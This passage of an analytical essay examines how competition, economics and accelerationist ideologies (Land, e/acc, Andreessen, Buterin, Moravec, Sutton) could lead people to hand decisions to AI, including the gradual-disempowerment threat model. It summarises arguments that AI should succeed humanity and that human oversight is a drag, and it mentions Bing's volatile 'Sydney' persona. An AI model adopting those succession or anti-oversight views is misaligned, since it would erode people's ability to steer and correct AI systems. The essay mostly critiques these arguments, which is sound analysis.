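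The reviewer's deeper complaint is that Ball leaves out virtue. Ball hopes AI will help people ask bolder questions and know more. The reviewer argues that knowledge alone won't make anyone care about human autonomy, and would rather have AI that helps people become better and freer. The reviewer may be right about what makes a good society, but this does little to solve the competitive problem. A virtuous owner who keeps human review still loses customers to a careless one, unless the customers are also virtuous and will pay more.

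### How long it would take

Suppose that firms without human review hold 10 percent of a market and grow 15 percent a year, while firms with review hold the other 90 percent and grow 10 percent a year. The firms without review start at one ninth of the others' size and gain on them by a factor of 1.15/1.10, or about 1.045, each year. They match the others' size, and so hold half the market, after ln 9 / ln(1.15/1.10) years, or about 49 years. If they grow 50 percent a year while the others still grow 10 percent, the yearly factor is about 1.36 and they need about 7 years.

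| Years from the start | Share of firms without review, growing 15% against 10% | Share of firms without review, growing 50% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 34% |
| 10 | 15% | 71% |
| 20 | 21% | 98% |
| 49 | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

In 49 years, laws, technologies and most of the firms will have changed. Seven years is barely enough time for a legislature to notice the problem, pass a law and defend it in court.

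The calculation so far leaves out losses from mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. Suppose the firms without review lose a fraction L of their business to these mistakes every year, through compensation, repairs and lost customers. The smaller advantage disappears when 1.15 × (1 − L) = 1.10, so L is about 4.3 percent. At that level these firms keep 10 percent of the market indefinitely, and above it their share shrinks. The larger advantage disappears at a loss of about 27 percent a year.

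The firms without review could also lose business all at once, if the AI model they all use had a fault. A disaster that halved their business about once every sixteen years would cancel the smaller advantage as fully as a steady loss would. But nothing would go wrong for the first fifteen years, and their share would rise from 10 to about 18 percent. During that time, the firms with review would look badly managed, and their shareholders would ask why they were paying for review.

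The example also leaves out that firms can switch from one group to the other. A manager who sees faster rivals can drop human review within weeks, so the practice could disappear long before market shares change much. Managers could bring human review back after a disaster if they still employ people who know how to do it.

### When societies stop needing people

Ball's argument starts with companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), published twenty-one months before his lecture, applied similar reasoning to whole societies. The paper defines disempowerment as people losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Its scenario requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an AI system that plots to seize power.

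Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

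In the paper's example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income, and what they want has less influence on what companies produce. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to other jobs, but AI might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

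The paper presents a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. If the model is right, a few years of rising wages would not show that workers are safe.

Competition is one of several pressures to hand decisions over to AI. Firms can add AI systems much more easily than staff, because a human expert needs years of training and a copy of an AI system needs only computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few such costs for AI systems. If firms and students think that machines will soon take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which leaves fewer people able to check the machines' work.

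Culture has traditionally depended on people to keep ideas alive, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and spread stories or arguments could keep such an idea going without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The case illustrates a cultural pattern that suits machines, but people did most of the spreading, so it is weak evidence about a culture that no longer needs them.

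Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped to push states towards public education and wider political rights. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy with oil money, although it was already one when it found the oil. The argument about force is harder to answer. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If he can automate them, he no longer has to worry that they will refuse, and with good enough surveillance he may be able to stop the crowd from gathering.

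The paper argues that using one of these systems to protect another can reduce people's power in the first. If a government taxes AI companies' profits and pays every citizen an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on the government's payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. A remedy for their lost economic power therefore reduces their political power. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the resulting laws can make them richer still.

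The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which the authors think could plausibly end in extinction. Far more has to go wrong for the second outcome, because many people have savings, pensions and votes as well as wages, and they would have to lose the use of all of them.

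### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in this scenario slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He calls the scenario technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops by its own logic and society merely absorbs the effects. He also objects that all its feedback loops make matters worse and none slows the decline. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and take different paths in different countries, so its spread could stall or reverse. He borrows the historian Roland's image of inventors opening a door that people can still decide whether to walk through.

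The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and they explain why this might not happen. Roland's door is also harder for a firm to refuse once its rivals have gone through it. But Kulveit and colleagues write much more about how resistance could fail than about how it might succeed, and governments have restrained profitable industries before.

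Jedlička's more original point is that expecting AI to take over can itself change what people do. When depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. People who are convinced that AI will take over might similarly stop learning skills or defending institutions, or they might rebel and prevent it. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. On this view, it matters after all that Ball's consensus is unspoken, because people can't organise against an expectation they haven't heard of.

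All of this is theory supported by historical analogy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part of the scenario into a flowchart, from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. The flowchart helps show where somebody could step in, but it doesn't test whether one stage leads to the next. The paper suggests that much of the work would be managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs. If the argument about state payments is right, meeting those needs would keep people alive but wouldn't give them back any influence.

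Testing the hypothesis properly would require the kind of data that Kulveit and colleagues propose to collect, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. If both rose sharply while strikes, elections and boycotts had as much effect as they do now, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### The case that adoption will be slow

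The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in "AI as Normal Technology", their essay in AI Snake Oil. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products, and expect large economic effects to take decades.

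Narayanan returned to the subject in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that compares AI with electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop the alternative, which was to carry power to wherever workers needed it and rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. That also required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training people. Narayanan thinks this kind of reorganisation has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering, where coding agents spread early.

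Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-records company Epic seemed to work well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

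They argue that headlines also exaggerate how much AI is used in ordinary work. About 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. That estimate is now more than two years old and predates most of today's agents.

This is good evidence against a sudden takeover of the economy, but weaker evidence that people will keep making the decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs already uses old-fashioned software to decide some survivors' benefits without a person. Slow adoption is also consistent with gradual disempowerment. Factories took 40 years to electrify, which is not much less than the 49 years in the slower market example.

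Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Ball about how much human control is worth to the organisation that pays for it. The first two predict that people and organisations will stay in control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. Firms would then keep human supervisors because they are useful, whereas Ball's company has no use for them. Both views could be right about different markets. An advertising agency that tests a thousand slogans a day loses little when one is terrible, so a person who approves each slogan is mostly a cost. A firm that designs bridges could lose far more from one bad design, so it would be foolish to save money by removing human approval.

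Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may be right, but people can keep their jobs and still lose the power to make decisions, like the benefits official who only explains what the software decided. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco think recursive self-improvement is only months away, and if they are right, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to what happens with AI.

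### Making firms pay for their errors

In the market example, mistakes slow a firm down because the firm bears the losses, but often the losses fall on someone else. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses some interest, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. The bank can then gain an advantage over its competitors by dropping human review, even if the harm to applicants is much greater than the savings.

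Liability law can put the cost back on the firm. If courts made firms without review pay damages worth more than 4.3 percent of their business each year, the smaller growth advantage would disappear. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it from risking a catastrophe. Victims also have to show what went wrong, which is difficult if their refusal letter doesn't list the evidence.

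Insurance could help with the fifteen good years before a disaster, because it replaces a rare loss with a yearly premium. An insurer could charge less to firms that keep a qualified reviewer, which would give managers an immediate reason to keep one. But insurers set prices from past losses, and a new AI model has no long record of them. Insurers also rely on their customers not all making claims at once. A fault shared by many customers could cause exactly that, so insurers might exclude such faults or charge more than anyone would pay to cover them.

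Regulation can bind every competitor in a market, so no firm loses customers by obeying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. They also acknowledge credible concerns that such rules are already too burdensome.

Their example from finance suggests a kind of rule that holds firms back less. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far but otherwise let it run at full speed. Nobody went back to approving each trade by hand. A safeguard like this barely slows a firm's growth, so competition gives firms much less reason to drop it than to drop a reviewer who reads every file. But it does not catch errors too small or too scattered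 to trigger it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will be reliable regulators, partly because AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt and partly because governments also have rivals. A state that insists on human decisions in defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that doesn't. A government can require every bank in its territory to keep human reviewers, but no authority can require this of every army in the world.

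## Techno-optimism and accelerationism

A business owner may reluctantly drop human review for fear of falling behind rivals, but some writers welcome this competitive pressure. Techno-optimists believe that technology and markets solve most human problems if left free, so slowing them down does harm. Accelerationists believe that people should speed up capitalism and technology instead of restraining them. Both views have followers among the people who fund and build AI.

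Most of these writers think regulators make too many decisions, but they disagree about who should make them instead. Some would leave them to buyers and sellers, others to planners with good computers, and the philosopher Nick Land thinks nobody will be in charge. Few of them discuss handing particular decisions to AI systems. But if a society comes to believe that technology may not be restrained, nobody will be able to take a decision back from an AI system.

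### Markets as a force of nature

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) describes a new faith among the writers, hackers and capitalists of the US West Coast, which joined two groups that had once fought each other. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippie protesters in People's Park in Berkeley. One man died, and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Less than thirty years later, the heirs of both sides agreed that computer networks would set everyone free. The left expected an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without censorship, while the right expected an electronic marketplace where anyone could become a successful entrepreneur. Believers could hold both hopes at once because they expected the technology to fulfil them.

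In the market version, engineers and entrepreneurs take over from the government as political and legal authorities wither away. Individuals deal directly with one another and with their software, and engineers build tools, such as encryption and digital money, that make regulations unnecessary. Barbrook and Cameron cite the executive editor of *Wired*, who held that the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution were the same thing. If he was right, regulating a market would be futile, and voters would have nothing to decide.

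Barbrook and Cameron responded with historical examples. The British government had spent £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, on the Difference Engine, an early mechanical computer. IBM built its first programmable digital computer after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and federal money funded the internet for most of its first twenty years. Hobbyists invented the personal computer. The development of computing looked like a force of nature, but it resulted partly from officials choosing to spend public money and from amateurs who weren't working for profit.

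The model they admired, though, was Minitel, an online network that the French state launched by giving away terminals. The web had overtaken it long before its operator closed it in 2012, which suggests that a government can start an industry without being the best judge of where it should go.

Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, interviewed Barbrook about the essay's debt to Marx and Engels. The debt shows in the essay's explanation that the faith spread because it suited well-paid engineers, who could keep the hippies' ideals while accepting market discipline.

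### Capital with nobody in charge

The English philosopher Nick Land was writing about runaway markets at about the same time, but he didn't promise that they would bring freedom. His 1994 essay "Meltdown", collected in *Fanged Noumena*, describes history since the Renaissance as a single process in which trade and technology reinforce each other. In his account, markets eventually "learn to manufacture intelligence" while politicians try to gain control.

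Land's later and more readable essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains the process through feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, switching off the heating when a room gets too warm so that the temperature returns to where it was. Under positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise grows into a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry amplify each other in this way. Regulators try to provide negative feedback, and he compares their failure to a brake failure.

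In Land's "Meltdown", even rich investors don't control the process, and they profit from it only by conforming to the rule of maximum profit. Land calls man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome, and in the later essay he calls mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master". The owners in Dean Ball's lecture are in a similar position to Land's investors, but Ball wants people to resist.

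Land could also be funny about it. In "Meat", another essay in the collection, two companies run by Coke and Pepsi have replaced the Republican and Democratic parties. Soft-drink sales determine how they govern, so citizens can choose between the two by buying their colas but can't choose any other government. AI-based stock markets run Coke and Pepsi, which has almost eliminated human idiosyncrasy. Corruption has fallen and the economy grows by 17 percent a year, but America's social fabric has rotted away.

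Land's most useful idea is that people may have less time to make decisions in future than they had in the past, although they tend to assume they will have as much. In his view, by the time the public starts to discuss acceleration, doing anything would take too long, so "events increasingly just happen". An official with six minutes for each file is in much the same position. But Land offers no measurements, and people have sometimes regained control of a fast process by installing automatic controls, as regulators did with circuit breakers after the Flash Crash.

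It is hard to tell whether Land advocates all this or only predicts it. He writes that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it", which sounds like advocacy, though advocacy would make little difference if mankind is only a host.

### Planners with better computers

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to separate acceleration from capitalism in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published on the website Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. They thought Land had confused speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but only towards what makes money, so people get "marginally better consumer gadgetry" instead of space travel or a shorter working week.

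Srnicek and Williams would move decisions from markets to planners who use big data and economic models. One of their examples is Project Cybersyn, an attempt by Chile's socialist government in the early 1970s to manage the economy using computers. They concede that it failed, and blame the political and technical limits of the time. They also warn against trusting models blindly, as banks did before 2008, but blame that crisis on illegitimate authority rather than on mathematics.

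In Srnicek and Williams's scheme, people stay in charge and computers help them understand the economy, so it involves delegation at most. But it is unclear which people would be in charge. Srnicek and Williams are impatient with open assemblies, and they define real democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than its procedures. They want a "collectively controlled legitimate vertical authority" but don't explain how the collective would control it. David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise applies to planners too. Defining democracy by its results also makes it easier to argue that an AI system with better results is more democratic than a vote.

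Land dismissed left-wing accelerationism. He holds that anything able to keep accelerating society is capital, so a left-wing version cannot get far. This makes his claim true by definition, so no success by a planner could count against it. His observation that the left-wing version had turned back into traditional socialist politics is a stronger objection. A contributor to e-flux (2025) looked back on "a brief age of manifestos" and conceded that manifestos left a lot to the reader.

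### From thermodynamics to a duty

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, treats faster AI development as a moral duty. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. Journalists later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who fear advanced AI.

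Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the reasoning behind the movement. It goes roughly like this:

1. Matter can rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become good at doing this.
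3. Life is matter of this kind, and evolution favours the forms that replicate best. Intelligence helps living things to adapt faster.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Competition among varied organisations adapts better than control from above.
6. People should therefore help the process to accelerate.

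The last step is a claim about what people should do, and it doesn't follow from the earlier steps, which only describe what tends to happen. Jezos and bayeslord connect the two by writing that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", but a tendency is not a will, and people often resist tendencies. A reader who commented on the post imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back for younger organisms. The doctor may be right about where the nutrients would go, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

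The claim that the process is inevitable gives people no reason to support it. An inevitable process would happen without their help, and if people can hold it back, they still need a reason not to. Regulators also consume energy and produce entropy, so there is no basis in physics for calling markets natural and regulators unnatural.

A premise about value would repair the argument. Jezos and bayeslord come close to one when they discuss what follows if someone wants more intelligence in the universe. Many people might accept that goal, but the argument would then rest on it rather than on thermodynamics. Someone who also values human self-government could accept all of the physics and still vote to slow down.

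The physics has a gap of its own. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the core of e/acc as the idea that thermodynamics favours ever more complex and intelligent life. To support it, Jezos and bayeslord rely on a result in the physics of heat that compares a process with its own reverse. If a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k),

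where k is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. A process that produces 10k of entropy is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

But e/acc's argument depends on comparing different futures. Suppose a system can change in two ways. The first produces 10k of entropy and has a one in a million chance of happening in the next hour. The second produces 2k and has a one in ten chance. Each is more likely than its own reverse, as the formula requires, but the second is 100,000 times as likely as the first despite producing less entropy.

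Obstacles also affect what happens next. A tank of petrol can sit for years without burning, although burning it would produce plenty of entropy. England's own equations have separate terms for such obstacles, so the physics doesn't imply that whoever uses the most energy will prevail.

Jezos and bayeslord base their case for competition on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. If one of two equally large groups of firms doesn't grow and the other grows 20 percent a year, average growth is 10 percent in the first year and about 10.9 percent in the second, because the faster group now makes up more of the market. If every firm grew 10 percent a year, the average would stay at 10 percent. But "fitness" here means only growth, so a bank that gains on its rivals by dropping human review counts as fit even when loan applicants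 bear the errors.

The strongest part of the *Notes* is its criticism of central control, which doesn't depend on the physics or biology. Jezos and bayeslord argue that a regulator sees only part of the economy and uses simple models of it, that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below.

Part of Jezos and bayeslord's criticism of planners also applies to human oversight. They complain that planners use only models that people can interpret, and think this would make planners fail even with perfect information. John Danaher wanted people to be able to follow public decisions, but e/acc sees that requirement as what holds planners back.

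However, e/acc's warning about corruption at the top is also a reason not to hand decisions over to AI, because a fault in a widely shared AI model spreads as far as a corrupt planner's orders. Someone who accepts e/acc's case for variety should oppose giving a few AI systems lasting control over an economy.

Jezos and bayeslord want to leave decisions to the whole system, which would adapt "by itself", mainly through competition between firms. They also like the idea of new self-governing communities that compete for members. They contrast their view with transhumanism and have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the competitors need not be human. They aren't worried that unconscious machines might take over, because they expect conscious ones to have a thermodynamic advantage. They offer no experiment or observation to support this expectation.

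### Masters or hosts

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes a similar case with much less physics. Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web-browser company, and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that invests in AI companies. He wants buyers and sellers to make decisions. Like the economist Friedrich Hayek, he thinks that the people closest to the buyer have the useful information and that no central planner can collect it. The enemies he lists, which he says are ideas and not people, include central planning, bureaucracy, "tech ethics" and "risk management".

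Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who expects the machine to discard people. Andreessen instead writes that it "works for us" and that people will always be "the masters of technology", though he mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

Andreessen's best support for it is economic, since markets will go on serving people as long as people earn money to spend. He argues that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. Suppose an AI system can draft 10 contracts or 100 letters in an hour, and a person can draft 1 contract or 20 letters. The AI system gives up 10 letters for every contract it drafts, and the person gives up 20. So if computing power is scarce, it makes sense to leave letters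 to the person.

But the person can't charge more for the 20 letters they write in an hour than it would cost to have the AI system write them, which takes twelve minutes. If twelve minutes of computing costs a few cents, the person can earn at most a few cents an hour. Comparative advantage shows that people would have something useful to do, but not that the work would pay enough to live on, let alone enough to influence what companies produce.

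Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen concedes that machines take choices away by making decisions for people. He calls this "undoubtedly true" but thinks the freedom people gain from material abundance more than makes up for it. That may be true of a car's automatic gearbox, but abundance does less for the warehouse worker who was refused benefits and cannot get the decision reversed, since cheap goods won't get her case reopened. It would also be odd to call people masters if they had plenty of goods but made few decisions.

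Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI causes deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". This turns the argument that human control causes deaths into an accusation. Deaths in crashes that better driving software would prevent should be counted, but he leaves out deaths from faults that a delay would have given someone time to find, which should also be counted.

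| Whose view | Who loses decisions | Who or what gains them | Do people stay in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Californian ideology, as Barbrook and Cameron describe it | Governments | Entrepreneurs, engineers and their software | Yes, as individuals |
| Land | Governments, then everyone | A process that nobody steers | No |
| Srnicek and Williams | Markets and open assemblies | Planners with computer models | Yes, collectively |
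| Jezos and bayeslord | Regulators and planners | Competing organisations, human or not | Not necessarily |
| Andreessen | Regulators, planners and credentialed experts | Buyers, sellers and builders | Yes |

### Influence and resemblance

In a note to their post, Jezos and bayeslord credit Land for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen lists all three among his "patron saints", along with Kevin Kelly, who was the executive editor of *Wired* when Barbrook and Cameron wrote, so Andreessen's techno-optimism descends directly from the faith that they criticised in 1995.

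The list has 56 entries, however, and includes John Galt, a character in a novel. Listing a writer shows that Andreessen recommends them, but not that he accepts their conclusions. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land's vision seemed like fringe raving until tech billionaires and far-right thinkers took it up. Andreessen adopted Land's phrase and his picture of markets and technology as one machine. But he rejected Land's view that the machine will dispose of people, which is the part of Land's thinking most relevant to handing decisions over to AI.

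The investor Peter Thiel's connection to Land is even weaker. According to e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, Thiel backed a company started by the anti-democratic blogger Mencius Moldbug, whose blog influenced Land. Neither link shows that Land influenced Thiel.

Srnicek and Williams share e/acc's belief that existing institutions hold technology back, but Jezos and bayeslord don't cite them. Some earlier accelerationists don't want to be associated with e/acc. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by Xenogothic, a blogger who took part in the earlier debates, mocks it as a "centrist accelerationism".

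### Is it authoritarian?

*Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (Techdirt, 2025) argues that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative that it presents as inevitable. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes Andreessen's claim that his philosophy isn't political. Meyer has a point, because deciding what governments may not regulate is clearly a political decision. Andreessen also paraphrases a 1909 manifesto by the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later supported Mussolini, and includes Marinetti among his saints.

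Defenders find the charge of authoritarianism absurd. In a tweet reproduced by Xenogothic, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan and devoted to human abundance. Andreessen lists authoritarianism among his enemies, and Jezos and bayeslord warn against state surveillance. They see regulators who impose one plan on everybody as the authoritarians. The New Atlantis presents accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

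A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the real disagreement between accelerationists and their critics is whether markets make AI behave well without outside help. If markets do, regulators add little except delay, which explains how a decent person could be an accelerationist. But the people who buy AI are often not the people it affects. A benefits office, for example, buys software to please itself or its minister, not the claimants.

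Andreessen, Jezos and bayeslord want no ruler at all, so "authoritarian" is the wrong word for them. Their weakness is in how they would treat a majority that voted to slow AI down. Andreessen would regard the vote as causing deaths, and Jezos and bayeslord would expect it to hold civilisation back. Neither manifesto leaves room for the view that the voters were entitled to decide. Voters would still control many other things, but not how fast their own role shrinks.

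### An optimist who wants brakes

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a rival version of techno-optimism in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done immense good and that delaying it usually does harm. But he thinks people should choose which technologies to speed up, and he treats AI as a special case because it could produce minds that surpass human ones. He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic.

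Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. Vaccines and cleaner indoor air protect people from epidemics without police enforcing quarantines, and secure software protects them from hackers without surveillance of everyone online. He thinks freedom does better where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a decentralised government. Decisions would rest with many separate people and groups, each able to protect itself. He also prefers AI tools that keep a person closely involved over systems that act alone.

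Buterin's position answers the is-ought problem better than e/acc does, because he states what he values and argues from there. But it is harder to put into practice. A program that finds security flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them, so somebody has to judge which uses count as defensive. A company that builds whatever sells may also outcompete one that builds only defensive products.

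In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if defence wasn't enough. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that failed, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, even though he is an optimist who distrusts central power. The chips would keep running only if international bodies kept approving them.

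### After the slogan

By 2026, observers were saying that e/acc was dead as a subculture. One explanation is that it had got what it mainly wanted, which was for the government to leave technology companies alone, and so had less left to argue for. AI had also become ordinary, so believing in it no longer set anyone apart, and some of the programmers who had cheered it on were worrying about their own jobs.

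The movement's name has fallen out of use, but its backers still pursue its aims. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. On 1 January 2026, a16z reissued a podcast episode about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

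Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and signed one meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. Andreessen helped recruit staff for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, according to the *Washington Post*.

But the lobbyists haven't always won. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

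Accelerationism could explain these events, but so could ordinary self-interest. The article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a *New York Times* report that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to shift towards Trump. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. Investors in AI companies gain from light regulation whether or not they believe in accelerationism. OpenAI also asked the federal government to override state AI laws, without using e/acc's arguments about thermodynamics.

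The US government has not left decisions entirely to the market. In August 2025 it took a stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. This is consistent with Barbrook and Cameron's complaint that California's free-marketeers depended on defence contracts.

These orders shift decisions about AI from state legislatures and regulators to companies. They don't hand any decisions to AI systems, but some state laws protect people affected by AI decisions. Trump's December order singled out a 2024 Colorado law that, as passed, let people appeal certain automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, and have a person review the case where technically feasible. Someone who lobbies against such a rule may only want cheaper software, but without the rule, applicants rejected by the software lose a way to get the decision reversed.

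## Machines as humanity's successors or guardians

Accelerationists argue mostly about how fast AI should develop and who may slow it down. Two other ideas concern what eventually happens to people. Succession is the belief that advanced AI is humanity's rightful heir. Guardianship is the belief that a well-made superintelligence should look after people, who would live well but no longer make the major decisions.

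People often confuse both the successor and guardian ideas with accelerationism. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* calls the belief that humans should step aside for machines "effective accelerationism" (e/acc). The successor idea does overlap with e/acc, whose founders feel no particular allegiance to biology. But someone could want AI to succeed humanity and be content to wait a thousand years for it. The guardian idea developed mostly among people who fear AI, many of whom want to slow it down.

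### Mind children

In the best-known image of machines succeeding humanity, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), people benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Moravec estimated that imitating a whole human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second, scaling up from the computing needed to imitate the retina. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. He predicted that machines would then match people and improve themselves far faster than evolution could.

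Moravec softened this with a theory of personal identity. He imagined a robot surgeon that reads a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a simulation and discarding the tissue, until the patient wakes up in a new body. Moravec argued that the patient has survived, because a person is the pattern of activity in the head and not the flesh that carries it. By extension, machines that carried on human thought would be humanity in another form. But most of the machines he imagined would not be copies of anyone, and accepting that the patient survives the surgery gives little reason to think that anyone would survive in a machine designed from scratch.

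*Mind Children* is mostly a forecast. A decade later, in *Robot*, Moravec also advised people to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist now making this case. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk he said that people should not resist succession but prepare for it. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that it is bound to happen:

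1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, so nobody can settle how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are shakier than he allowed. Countries with no common government agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals had cheap substitutes and superintelligence may have none. The last step fits the history of humans and chimpanzees but fits the history of humans alone poorly, because the best mathematicians have seldom run anything larger than a department. Intelligence brings power only where the rules allow it, and for now people write the rules that determine whether AI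 systems can own property or sign contracts.

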